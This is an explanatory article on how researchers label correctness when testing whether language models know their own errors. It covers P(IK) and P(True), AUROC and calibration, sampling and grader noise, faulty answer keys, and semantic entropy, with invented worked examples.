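# How to label a language model's self-knowledge of its own errors

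## What a label for self-knowledge has to capture

Large language models sometimes answer questions incorrectly, and a wrong answer usually reads just like a right one. If something inside the model differed between the two, developers could use that difference to make the model hedge, decline to answer, or look up the answer. Researchers who look for such a difference study a model's self-knowledge of its errors, meaning information inside the model, or in its own reports, about how likely its answer is to be wrong.

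"Self-knowledge" is a weaker term than it sounds, since it does not imply that a model observes its own workings. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets a much stricter standard for introspection. A report must depend on internal states that the input alone does not reveal, and it must come from a representation *about* those states. Most research on error detection tests only whether information about errors is present in the model.

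For every answer in a test set, the researcher needs a label, which is the value to compare the candidate signal with. Most studies use objective correctness as the label, giving a 1 to an answer that matches a reference and a 0 to any other answer. This is the obvious choice for catching wrong answers. It is less clear whether it also measures how well a model tracks its own reliability, because correctness depends on the world as well as on the model.

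### Samples, activations, probes and scores

A language model can give different answers to the same question. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and a program then picks one. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same question gets the same answer each time. Sampling draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, so ten runs may give one answer or several. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw; at temperature 1 they stay as the model computed them. Agreement among repeated samples is a common estimate of the model's intrinsic confidence, meaning how strongly its output distribution favours an answer.

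To compute those probabilities, the model passes the text through many layers, each of which produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier, often little more than a weighted sum of activations, that a researcher trains to predict a label from them. *LLM Microscope* (2025) gives a compact example of the usual set-up, in which a classifier receives the question, the model's answer and the activations, and must predict whether the answer matches the reference. The classifier never sees the reference, which serves only to produce the training label. If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain information about correctness, but the model may not use it. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) repeats this caution from the older probing literature.

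Researchers then grade the resulting scores in two different ways. Calibration measures how closely the scores match the frequency of correct answers. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) gives the example of a model that reports 75% confidence over many questions, which is well calibrated if 75% of those answers are right. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on the order of the scores. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

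A score can do well on calibration and badly on AUROC, or the reverse. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, imagine a model that is right 60% of the time and attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for finding the errors. Halving all the scores of a well-calibrated model, on the other hand, would ruin its calibration but leave its AUROC unchanged.

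### Three quantities and one label

Both measures need a label, and studies often ask the correctness label to stand for three different things.

Self-knowledge of errors involves three quantities. The first is the chance that the answer is wrong, which depends on the answer and the world. For a single answer that already exists, this chance is 0 or 1; it becomes a real probability for an answer not yet sampled, or for a class of similar answers. The second is the model's internal estimate of that chance, in whatever form the estimate exists. The third is expressed confidence, which the model states in words or numbers. Yona and colleagues explicitly separate the internal estimate from correctness. Under their proposal, an honest "I am confident" would mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, which can be true of a wrong answer.

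The three can differ in practice, as an early study showed. In *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*, Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2020) gave trivia questions to BlenderBot, a 2.7-billion-parameter Facebook chatbot, and had people annotate its replies separately for correctness and for how confident they sounded. The bot got 4.8% of the test questions right. It answered 29% of them in a confident tone, and only 14% of those confident answers were correct. A predictor trained on the bot's internal representations predicted correctness much better than its wording did, so the representations contained information about its errors that was missing from its wording.

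*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) finds the same kind of gap in a much more capable model. Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, answered about 7,200 trivia questions and got 75.5% of them right. Its stated confidence and the probabilities of its answer tokens predicted correctness about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.76, but stated confidence predicted much better which answers the model would endorse when asked to check them. The model's own verdict is therefore another variable that a probe might pick up instead of correctness. Gemma usually endorsed its answers even when they were wrong, confirming 98% of the right ones and 68% of the wrong ones.

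The internal estimate may not be a single quantity. Token probabilities and agreement between samples both describe the output distribution. But *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models also store a representation of confidence while they answer, before anyone asks for a rating, and that it explains a good deal of the stated confidence that token probabilities leave unexplained. Stated confidence can be much cruder than the internal estimate. For the models and task in *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), it mainly separated outputs that looked plausible from those that didn't, and hardly reflected degrees of quality in the reasoning behind them.

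### P(True) and P(IK)

Mielke and colleagues had already trained a predictor on graded answers. Two years later, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic, gave later work much of its vocabulary. It tested models of 0.8 to 52 billion parameters and defined two quantities.

P(True) is the probability a model assigns to a proposed answer being right. The researchers sampled an answer from the model, showed it back to the model with the question, and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. They used the probability the model gave to (A) as P(True), so the method needed no training. Without worked examples in the prompt, the method did poorly, and most values were near 50%. It improved with twenty examples in the prompt and, at least on short-answer tasks, when the model also saw five of its own samples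 for the same question. Judging its own samples was harder for a model than judging options written by people, possibly because a model's own mistakes lie close to its boundary between valid and invalid answers.

P(IK), for "I know", comes before any answer. It is the probability a model assigns to the proposition that it will answer a given question correctly when sampled at temperature 1. To teach a model to produce this number, Kadavath and colleagues:

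1. sampled 30 answers to each question;
2. graded every sample, in the case of trivia by comparing text strings with the reference;
3. turned the grades into training data, so that a question with 20 right and 10 wrong samples appeared 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know";
4. added a small output unit to the model and trained it on those labels.

The repetition in the third step approximates a soft label, a value between 0 and 1. Kadavath and colleagues call the share of correct samples the "Ground Truth P(IK)", which here is 20/30, or about 0.67. They also trained the whole model, so their classifier was not a probe in the narrow sense of a classifier attached to an unchanged network.

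"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" describes P(True) as concerning an external fact, whether people would accept the answer as true, and P(IK) as "really a question about the model", since different models know different things. But in both cases the label came from a grader who compared answers with a reference. Labeling P(IK) this way treats a model that usually gets a question right as knowing the answer.

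The results were encouraging for their time. On held-out trivia questions, the largest model's P(IK) reached an AUROC of 0.864 and was very well calibrated. A classifier trained only on trivia carried over unevenly to other tasks, with AUROCs of 0.928 on arithmetic, 0.687 on writing Python functions, 0.624 on school mathematics problems and 0.606 on completing passages from stories. Training on the other tasks as well, except school mathematics, raised the AUROC to 0.853 on stories and 0.752 on school mathematics. P(IK) also responded to context that had not appeared in training. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the 52-billion-parameter model had a P(IK) of 18%. Placing a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question raised it to 78%.

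These numbers are from 2022, mostly for text predictors that had not yet been trained as assistants, so they are weak evidence of what current systems can do. The label is less dated. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a benchmark called Idk that samples several outputs per question and counts the question as known to a model if the share of correct outputs passes a threshold.

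Kadavath and colleagues acknowledged that a P(IK) classifier might learn how hard a question is for models in general, and that their analysis did not separate "the truth" from "what humans say".

### Right or wrong, confident or doubtful

Psychologists faced the same problem in studying people long before it arose for language models. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) starts from a table that crosses accuracy with confidence, and the same table applies to language models with little change.

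| | Confident | Doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| **Right** | known answer | lucky guess |
| **Wrong** | confident error | recognised error |

A correctness label fits known answers, which the grader marks correct and the model is confident in, and recognised errors, which the grader marks wrong and the model doubts. In both cases, a signal that tracks the model's doubt agrees with the label.

A label based on correctness counts a lucky guess as knowledge, even when the model had little to go on. Fleming and Lau give the extreme case of a person who performs a two-choice task at chance. Half the responses are right, but the person could not pick them out by introspection, because they are flukes.

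Confident errors pose the opposite problem. Yona and colleagues use the term "honest mistakes" for errors that the model would repeat if asked again and whose wording shows no uncertainty. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) points out that when a model asserts a popular misconception, anything computed from its output distribution reflects what the model believes, not whether the belief is true. Whether activations carry information about truth is disputed. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) cites a finding that when a model misremembers a fact, its internal states are indistinguishable from those for a correct answer, but trained probes in *The Confidence Manifold* did separate true from false on misconception questions.

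An invented example illustrates the effect of this mismatch. Suppose a model gives 100 answers: 60 known answers, 10 lucky guesses, 15 confident errors and 15 recognised errors. A probe reads the model's state perfectly and outputs "confident" or "doubtful" for each answer. Scored against correctness, with ties counted as half, its AUROC is about 0.68. The missing 0.32 comes entirely from the lucky guesses and confident errors, but a reader who saw only the AUROC would probably conclude that the probe is mediocre or that the model has a weak sense of its errors.

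0.68 is still the right number for somebody who wants to stop false answers from reaching users, since a confident error does as much harm as any other. But it doesn't measure whether the probe has found the model's own uncertainty.

Where to draw the line between "confident" and "doubtful" is also partly a choice. *Confidence Under the Hood* (2024) sorted GPT-4's answers into tables of this kind twice, once by the model's stated certainty and once by token probabilities. For token probabilities, it drew the line at the median, so about half of the answers count as "very certain" however high or low the probabilities are overall. The same wrong answer can therefore count as a confident error by one measure and a recognised error by the other.

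### Four questions, ten answers each

In this made-up example, somebody asks a model four questions and samples ten answers to each. The last column gives the share of samples that match the reference answer, which Kadavath and colleagues call Ground Truth P(IK).

| | The ten samples | Which answers are acceptable | Share matching the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Q1** | one answer, ten times | that answer | 1.0 |
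| **Q2** | four answers, given 4, 3, 2 and 1 times | only the most frequent | 0.4 |
| **Q3** | one answer, ten times | some other answer | 0 |
| **Q4** | four answers, given 4, 3, 2 and 1 times | all four, but the reference lists only the one given 3 times | 0.3 |

The model knows the answer to Q1 and is confidently wrong on Q3. Its samples agree equally often on both questions, so an observer couldn't use the counts to tell which is which, but the grader gives them opposite labels.

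Q2 can fall into either of two cells, depending on which answer is drawn. Each draw has a 40% chance of being right, so at the same low confidence the result is sometimes a lucky guess and sometimes a recognised error. "Lucky" is a little harsh, since the model favours the right answer over each of the alternatives.

Q4 has the same spread of answers as Q2, but the model has made no mistake. The grader marks seven of the ten samples wrong because the reference is incomplete. The samples vary in Q4 because the question has several good answers, and in Q2 because the model lacks the knowledge. Counting samples does not separate these two kinds of uncertainty. When Kadavath and colleagues computed AUROC for P(IK), they counted a question as known if more than half of the samples were correct. By that rule, Q2, Q3 and Q4 all get the label "I don't know".

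Questions with many good answers can also make the label too high. Kadavath and colleagues mention an example from the researcher Owain Evans, in which a model is asked to name a composite integer (a whole number that is the product of two smaller ones) between 1 and 100. A model that picked integers from that range at random would be right about three times in four, so its P(IK) would be about 0.75 even if it had no idea what a composite number is.

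## Turning graded answers into labels

Most test questions are less odd than the one about composite numbers, but every correctness label depends on similar choices: which questions to ask, how many answers to sample, who grades them, and what to do when the model is right only some of the time. These choices can change a result as much as switching detectors can, but papers often describe them in an appendix.

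### The standard procedure

*From Signals to Transfer* (2026), which compares uncertainty probes on seven question-answering datasets, follows a fairly typical current recipe:

1. Choose questions that have reference answers, in this case about 1,000 per dataset.
2. Let the model answer them.
3. Grade the answers. On three of the datasets, including the trivia set TriviaQA, a second language model decides whether an answer is correct. On the other four, a program extracts the final answer and compares it with the reference.
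4. Label each correct answer 1 and each incorrect answer 0.
5. Train the probe on 80% of the labelled answers and score it on the remaining 20%.

Most researchers choose short factual questions in the first step because these are easy to mark. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) recommends adding tasks that a program can check exactly, such as code that must pass a set of tests. This removes most of the judgement from the third step, but a model's performance on code is weak evidence of how well it remembers facts.

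### One answer or many

A single greedy answer takes little compute, is reproducible, and matches what users would get from a system that decodes greedily. But many deployed systems sample, and whether a single sampled answer is correct depends partly on chance. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) treats each grade as the toss of a biased coin that comes up "correct" with probability p, the model's true chance of answering correctly. The average grade of K samples is an estimate of p that is right on average. Its standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/K, so if p is 0.4, the standard error is about 0.15 with ten samples and 0.09 with the 30 that Kadavath and colleagues drew. The estimate applies only to the way the answers were produced, and a different prompt or temperature can change it.

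Luck puts a ceiling on the score of even a perfect predictor. Suppose a model has a 0.8 chance of answering each of 100 easier questions correctly and a 0.3 chance on each of 100 harder ones, and a predictor knows these chances exactly. The researcher draws one answer per question. On average, the easier questions give 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and the harder questions give 30 right and 70 wrong. AUROC compares each of the 110 right answers with each of the 90 wrong ones, which makes 9,900 pairs:

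- In 80 × 70 = 5,600 pairs, the right answer belongs to an easier question and the wrong answer to a harder one, so the predictor orders them correctly.
- In 30 × 20 = 600 pairs, it orders them the wrong way round.
- The other 3,700 pairs are ties, which count half.

The AUROC is (5,600 + 1,850)/9,900, or about 0.75. No predictor given only the questions can do better, but one also given the sampled answer might.

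If each question were answered ten times and labeled "known" when more than half of the answers were right, the same predictor would score about 0.96. It would also score 0.95 on single answers if the two chances were 0.95 and 0.05. The predictor is equally good in all three cases, so an AUROC of 0.75 means little without knowing how the questions vary in difficulty and how many answers each label is based on.

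The noise from grading only one answer per question does less harm in training than in testing. Given enough questions, a probe trained on these grades still does best by predicting the model's chance of success, such as 0.8 for easier questions and 0.3 for harder ones. Many questions with one answer each can therefore make a decent training set, but the test set needs several answers per question if the target is the model's chance of success.

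Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, tried several of these labels with probes that read a model's activations before it starts to answer. They used greedy success, the majority answer among five samples, "pass@5" (at least one of five samples is right) and the average success rate. On mathematics problems, the probe for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small open-weight model, had an AUROC of 0.84 for greedy success and 0.76 for the majority answer. The probe for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B did better on the majority answer, with 0.85 against 0.68 for greedy success. Neither label is the correct one, but they define different targets, so comparing results from two papers that use different labels is close to meaningless.

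### Mixed cases

When a model answers the same question several times, some answers may be right and others wrong. A soft label records the fraction that were right, so a question with 4 right answers out of 10 gets 0.4. AUROC needs two classes, so a researcher who wants to report it has to choose a cutoff. Kadavath and colleagues usually used one half, but for school mathematics they sometimes used a quarter, because their model got few of those problems right more than half the time. The lower cutoff was sensible, but it means that "I know" stands for a lower success rate in mathematics than in trivia.

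Another option is to discard questions that a model answers correctly only some of the time. In *Learning to Trust Your Feelings*, Liang, Song and colleagues (2024) had models answer each question five times, using questions that GPT-3.5 had written from Wikipedia passages. They called a question "known" only if all five answers were correct and "unknown" only if all five were incorrect. A linear probe on the activations at the end of the question then predicted the label with a maximum accuracy above 85% in most set-ups.

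The grading made this filter stricter than it sounds. Liang and colleagues gave each answer a consistency score, based on measures such as word overlap with the reference. Answers above the 65th percentile counted as correct and those below the 35th as incorrect. The 30% in between counted as neither, and one such answer was enough to exclude a question. Because the cut-offs are percentiles, about 35% of the answers would count as incorrect even if the model never made a mistake.

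A unanimity rule can raise reported accuracy even when the grading is flawless. With the two kinds of question from the earlier calculation, the perfect predictor correctly predicts the grades of 75% of single answers without the filter. If only questions with five matching grades are kept, it predicts about 99% of them correctly, but three quarters of the questions are gone. Some of the gain is legitimate, because five matching grades are much less likely than a single grade to be luck. The rest comes from dropping the questions that are hardest to predict. For example, a question that the model has an even chance of getting right passes the filter only one time in sixteen.

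Liang and colleagues also provide some evidence on the missing mixed questions. In a later step, they trained reward models, which score answers for use in further training, and reported accuracy separately for known, unknown and mixed questions. For all five models, accuracy was lowest on the mixed questions, at 58% to 78%, compared with 66% to 94% on the known and 82% to 89% on the unknown. A reward model serves a different purpose from a probe, so these numbers do not show how the probe would have done on mixed questions. They do make it unlikely that the probe's 85% accuracy would hold for all questions.

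In *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) labeled only the answers on which their graders agreed. An answer got a positive label if an automatic check found that the reference or context supported it and two other quality scores were both above their medians. It got a negative label if all three results were the opposite, and no label if they conflicted. The probe's average accuracy of 84.32% over 15 kinds of task therefore applies to the clearer cases. Such a filter is reasonable for building a training set, but a paper that also applies it to the test set should report how many questions it removed and, ideally, how the probe performs on them.

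### Grader error

So far we have assumed that the grader makes no mistakes. If a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and the grader mismarks 5% of both the right and the wrong answers, it will mark 95 of the 100 wrong answers as errors, along with 45 right ones. Of the 140 answers labelled as errors, 32% are then actually correct. With the same grader, the share of false error labels would be about 14% for a model that is right 75% of the time and 50% for one that is right 95% of the time. A grader that was good enough for the weaker models of a few years ago may therefore be inadequate for current ones.

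Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, worked out what this does to AUROC. If the grader's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's scores, their result simplifies to

measured AUROC − 0.5 = (true AUROC − 0.5) × (a + b − 1),

where *a* is the share of "correct" labels that are true and *b* is the share of "error" labels that are true. In the example, *a* is 0.994 and *b* is 0.679, which gives a factor of about 0.67. A perfect detector would score 0.84, and a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 would score 0.70. Ielanskyi and colleagues give a simpler formula that uses only the grader's error rate and would put the perfect detector at 0.95, but it fits only when right and wrong answers are equally common.

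Falling AUROCs on stronger models can therefore be partly due to label noise. When Lugoloobi and colleagues let GPT-OSS-20B reason for longer, its accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the AUROC of their linear probe fell from 0.78 to 0.64. Label noise probably explains little of that drop, because a more flexible probe using the same labels fell only from 0.79 to 0.76, and bad labels should have lowered the AUROC of both probes.

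Random grading mistakes don't change how detectors rank against each other if the sample is large enough. Mistakes that correlate with a detector's scores can make a worse detector look better, and word-overlap grading regularly produces them. ROUGE-L, a measure from summarisation research, is based on the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with the reference, and its usual version penalises extra words. If the reference is a two-word name and the model gives that name in a correct twelve-word sentence, the score is 0.29, just under the common pass mark of 0.3. If the reference is "10 December 1993" and the model answers "12 December 1993", the score is 0.67 and the wrong answer passes.

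*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) measured how the choice of grader affects the scores of six detection methods. The study labeled answers from two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, to questions from three datasets, once with ROUGE-L and once with GPT-4o mini as judge. Three people also each marked 200 of Mistral's answers. Agreement with the human verdict was 0.72 for the judge and 0.14 for ROUGE-L. The sample was built around cases where the two graders disagreed, so these figures compare the graders on contested cases and are not error rates for ordinary data.

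Switching the grader from ROUGE-L to the judge mattered most for Mistral on a set of Google search questions. Perplexity, which measures how improbable the answer's tokens were on average, dropped from an AUROC of 0.852 to 0.584. The paper calls this a 45.9% drop, but it divides by the lower score; relative to the original score, the drop is about 31%. The ranking of the methods also changed. eRank led with 0.925 under ROUGE-L but fell to 0.678 under the judge, behind semantic entropy (0.729), which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning. Several scores for Llama went up, however, so the claim that word overlap generally inflates detectors' scores is too strong.

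Answer length explains much of this. In *The Illusion of Progress*, answers of more than 100 tokens consistently fell below the ROUGE-L pass mark, whether or not they were true. Repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers, which adds no information, raised an AUROC from 0.852 to 0.964.

Santilli and colleagues explain how an irrelevant property like this can produce a good score. One common measure of uncertainty multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. Each factor is below 1, so longer answers tend to get a lower product and look more uncertain. If the grader also fails long answers, a long, correct answer is counted as an error that the measure caught. Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty methods with seven graders, four datasets and four models, and the ranking of the methods depended on the grader. They also had four people rate each of 450 answers. Judge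 models agreed best with the human raters. Graders based on word overlap or embedding similarity mostly did poorly, partly because their results depended heavily on the pass mark the researcher chose.

Researchers who can choose their grader can easily favor a detection method, even by accident. When Ielanskyi and colleagues picked the most favorable grader for each method, perplexity ranked in the top three in 44% of cases instead of 12.5%, and answer length alone did so in 56% instead of 31%.

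Judge models are a clear improvement, and for short answers they now come close to strict matching. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), two open-weight judges agreed with a strict string-matching program on 96.6% and 95.9% of 1,770 results, and most disagreements involved answers the program could not parse. This is reassuring, but the 3% to 4% disagreement is close to the 5% in the calculation above, and two graders can agree when both are wrong. A judge can also miss a model's errors because it tends to make the same ones. Santilli and colleagues warn that using the same model as judge and as part of the uncertainty method could inflate the result.

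Ielanskyi and colleagues suggest computing the AUROC separately for several judges and prompts and averaging the results. With a single judge, the standard deviation of the estimate could reach 0.04, about as large as many differences between methods. Using four judges roughly halved it, and using more than about ten reduced it little further. Averaging won't remove an error that all the judges share, so a sample of human-marked answers is still necessary.

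### Wrong and incomplete references

Even a careful grader produces bad labels if the answer key is bad. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) built *SimpleQA Verified*, a filtered set of 1,000 questions, partly because OpenAI's SimpleQA, a popular test of factual recall, had noisy and incorrect labels.

Audits from 2026 give very different error rates, depending on the subject and on how the auditors chose what to check. In *Jais 3* (2026), screening by language models and review by native speakers removed at most 3.1% of the items from any of fourteen benchmarks. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes errors in more than half of the annotations in BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries.

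Even a low rate of wrong references can matter, because they can be concentrated among the answers that the grader marks incorrect. In *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026), one researcher checked 100 TriviaQA references against online sources and found three that were wrong. All three belonged to a group of 25 questions on which the model had been graded incorrect, so 12% of the error labels in that group rest on a wrong reference. The model may still have been wrong on those three, and 25 questions is a very small sample. Another five references were incomplete because they left out other acceptable answers.

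Incomplete references cause trouble in mathematics too. *Noisy Data is Destructive* examined a set of problems that earlier researchers had deliberately paired with wrong answers to study the effect of noise. It excluded 16.4% of the set because the supposedly wrong answer was either a second valid solution or the reference answer in another form.

Disagreement with the models reveals some bad references. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) flagged questions in cybersecurity benchmarks when at least half of the tested models chose the same answer and it differed from the reference. An automated check against official sources found that 23.8% of the flagged references were wrong, but in 65.4% of cases the reference was right and the models had made the same mistake. A researcher who trusted the consensus would have erased many genuine errors, starting with the confident ones.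 Because the study checked only flagged questions, it does not extend the 23.8% to the benchmarks as a whole.

### Why use correctness at all

Despite these faults, correctness is a good starting point. Users care about it, and an outsider can check it without having access to the model's internals or trusting its self-reports. The same answer key also works for models with different architectures.

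The main objection to correctness labels is that they depend on the world as well as on the model's answer. Suppose a model names the head of some government, and that person resigns overnight. The next morning the model gives the same answer with the same activations, but the label has changed from 1 to 0. Correcting the reference answer can also change the label without any change in the model. A probe on the activations can therefore match the correctness label only as far as the model's state happens to correlate with the facts.

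In practice they often overlap, because models usually learn facts from texts that are mostly right. This overlap is why probes trained on correctness work as well as they do. It varies between question sets, and should be large for ordinary trivia and small for popular misconceptions, where the training text is misleading.

*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) points out that matching a supplied reference and being factually correct are different criteria, and that benchmark papers should specify which one they use. Agreement among human raters doesn't establish that the answers are factually correct if all the raters were told to compare them with the reference.

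A probe that predicts errors on new questions seems useful for a warning system, whether or not the model "senses" its errors, provided that the test labels are good. It is harder to tell whether the probe's information had to come from the model's activations. Comparing the probe with crude predictors that don't use the activations helps answer this.

Lugoloobi and colleagues ran such a comparison on their mathematics problems. For greedy answers by Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.64 for a classifier that saw only which words the question contained and 0.61 for one that saw only its length. The activations evidently added information that these classifiers lacked. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, however, question length alone reached 0.73, higher than the linear probe's 0.68.

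Answer length can also predict errors nearly as well as an uncertainty measure. With labels from a judge model, *The Illusion of Progress* found that the variation in length among Llama's sampled answers had an average AUROC of 0.751, against 0.773 for semantic entropy. Santilli and colleagues, however, found that length ranked last once a judge marked the answers. This may be because they asked for a single brief sentence, which leaves less room for length to vary, but neither study tested this explanation.

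*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) shows how bad labels can make even this kind of test hard to interpret. The study compared two of its four probes with a simple length rule, and the rule scored higher in all 20 runs. But the stored labels also marked some correct answers as errors, for instance when a model wrote "true" and the reference was "yes". Questions with yes/no or lettered references supplied 47% of the smaller model's apparent errors. Not all of those labels were wrong, but the probes had trained on them, and a probe trained on such labels can learn the grader's quirks as well as the model's mistakes.

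The reply therefore shows that a probe that predicts errors is useful even if it mostly picks up on long questions, but it doesn't show that the model has self-knowledge. The probe is evidence about the model's own state only if it predicts errors better than anything that could be computed from the text, and even that may not be enough.

### Labels for the four questions

The four invented questions show how much the choice of scheme matters. The table is based on the assumptions that the greedy answer is the one the model gives most often in ten samples, which is usually but not always true, and that the grader follows the reference exactly.

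| | Greedy answer | More than half right | Unanimous samples only | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Q1** | 1 | 1 | known | 1.0 |
| **Q2** | 1 | 0 | dropped | 0.4 |
| **Q3** | 0 | 0 | unknown | 0 |
| **Q4** | 0 | 0 | dropped | 0.3 |

Only Q2 gets different labels under the greedy scheme and the second scheme. Its most frequent answer is right, so the greedy label is 1, but six of its ten samples are wrong, so the second label is 0. The soft label of 0.4 describes this best, though with ten samples it could easily have been 0.3 or 0.5.

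Q3 counts as an error under every scheme. The unanimity rule drops Q2 and Q4. The samples agree equally on the remaining questions, Q1 and Q3, so even a probe that measured intrinsic confidence perfectly would do no better than chance at identifying the error.

The choice of scheme hardly matters for Q4, because its list of reference answers is incomplete. If the list included all four acceptable answers, Q4 would get a 1, a 1, "known" and 1.0, the same labels as Q1. More samples would only confirm that about 30% of the answers match the incomplete list, so someone has to notice that the question has several acceptable answers.

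## Separating missing knowledge from questions with several answers

Someone can correct Q4's label by completing its reference list by hand, but doing this for thousands of questions is a lot of work. It would help if the model's own answers showed why they vary. However, the ten answers to Q4 have exactly the same spread as the ten answers to Q2.

Researchers usually measure this spread with entropy. If a model gives its possible answers with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

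H(p) = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …).

Entropy is zero when the model always gives the same answer, and it rises as the answers spread out more evenly. With shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, it is about 1.28 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), compared with a maximum of 1.39 for four answers. Q2 and Q4 therefore both have an entropy of 1.28, although the model lacks knowledge only on Q2.

The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model has not learned, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from variability in the data itself, for instance when several replies are equally valid. Better training data can reduce epistemic uncertainty, but no amount of training removes aleatoric uncertainty. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and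 colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with two medical questions. If a model is asked which hormone is missing in type 1 diabetes and divides its probability between insulin and cortisol, it has a gap in its knowledge, because only insulin is correct. If it is asked which drug is prescribed for type 2 diabetes, even a model with perfect medical knowledge could reasonably name different drugs on different runs, because doctors prescribe several.

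### Semantic entropy

Some of the variation in a model's answers is only a matter of wording. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues proposed in 2023, removes this by grouping answers with the same meaning before computing the entropy:

SE(x) = −Σ p(c|x) ln p(c|x), where p(c|x) is the sum of p(s|x) over all answers s in group c.

Here x is the question, s is an answer in a particular wording, and c is a group of answers that mean the same thing. In the simplest version, the researcher estimates p(c|x) as the share of sampled answers in c. If a model answers "Paris" five times and "The capital is Paris" five times, the entropy over wordings is 0.69 but the semantic entropy is 0.

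Grouping the answers takes judgement, which researchers usually leave to another language model. That model has to decide, for example, whether "1993" and "10 December 1993" are the same answer. If it puts them in separate groups, semantic entropy goes up even though the belief of the model being tested has not changed.

Grouping doesn't help with Q2 and Q4, because their four answers already differ in meaning. Both questions keep a semantic entropy of 1.28.

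### Training a probe on semantic entropy

Computing semantic entropy requires several samples per question, which takes a lot of compute in a deployed system. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) therefore trained linear probes to estimate it from the activations of a single run. They sampled several answers to each training question, computed the semantic entropy, and split the questions into "high" and "low" at a threshold. They trained the probes to predict this label rather than whether the answer was correct.

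Such a label needs no reference answers, so a wrong or incomplete answer key can't corrupt it, although bad grouping still can. It also depends only on the model, so unlike a correctness label, it doesn't change when the facts do. Kossen and colleagues reported that their probes predicted errors on unfamiliar datasets better than probes trained on correctness did. This may be because a correctness probe also learns what makes questions hard in its training dataset.

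However, even a perfect probe would have the same flaws as semantic entropy. It would flag Q4 as readily as Q2, and it would mark both Q1 and the confident error on Q3 as "low".

Semantic entropy is also only a moderate predictor of errors in some tests. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (van Dijk, 2026) reports that it had an AUROC of 0.70 for Mistral-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. A probe that was trained on correctness and read how the model distributes its attention over the text reached 0.78. The 0.70 comes from another group's experiments, so the gap is only a rough guide. Still, someone with good correctness labels for the kind of question they care about probably has little reason to train on semantic entropy instead.

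### Why the answers alone are not enough

Tomov and colleagues put the distinction into a formula. Let p be the model's distribution over meanings and p∗ the true distribution over answers. The total uncertainty is the cross-entropy between the two, and it splits into

H(p∗) + KL(p∗‖p).

The first term is the entropy of the true distribution and represents aleatoric uncertainty. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of p∗ᵢ ln(p∗ᵢ/pᵢ) over the answers, which Tomov and colleagues use to measure epistemic uncertainty. It is zero only if the model's distribution matches the true one.

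To apply this to the four invented questions, we assume that the model's probability for each answer equals that answer's share of its ten samples, and that the true distribution for Q4 is the 4:3:2:1 split the model produces.

| | Entropy of the model's answers | Aleatoric, H(p∗) | Epistemic, KL(p∗‖p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Q1** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Q2** | 1.28 | 0 | 0.92 |
| **Q3** | 0 | 0 | very large |
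| **Q4** | 1.28 | 1.28 | 0 |

The model gives Q2's only right answer a probability of 0.4, so the epistemic uncertainty for Q2 is −ln 0.4, or 0.92. If the four answers to Q4 should be equally likely instead, its aleatoric uncertainty rises to 1.39 and its epistemic uncertainty rises to 0.12. Computing these values for a question with several acceptable answers therefore requires knowing how likely each answer should be.

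When every question has exactly one right answer, entropy is a sensible proxy for epistemic uncertainty, and Tomov and colleagues prove why. If there are four possible answers and the entropy is at least 1.28, no answer, including the right one, can have a probability above about 0.46, so the epistemic uncertainty must be at least 0.77. Low entropy doesn't guarantee low epistemic uncertainty, because the model may put most of its probability on a wrong answer. But if the model's average error is small, such confident mistakes must be fairly rare, so low entropy usually goes with low epistemic uncertainty.

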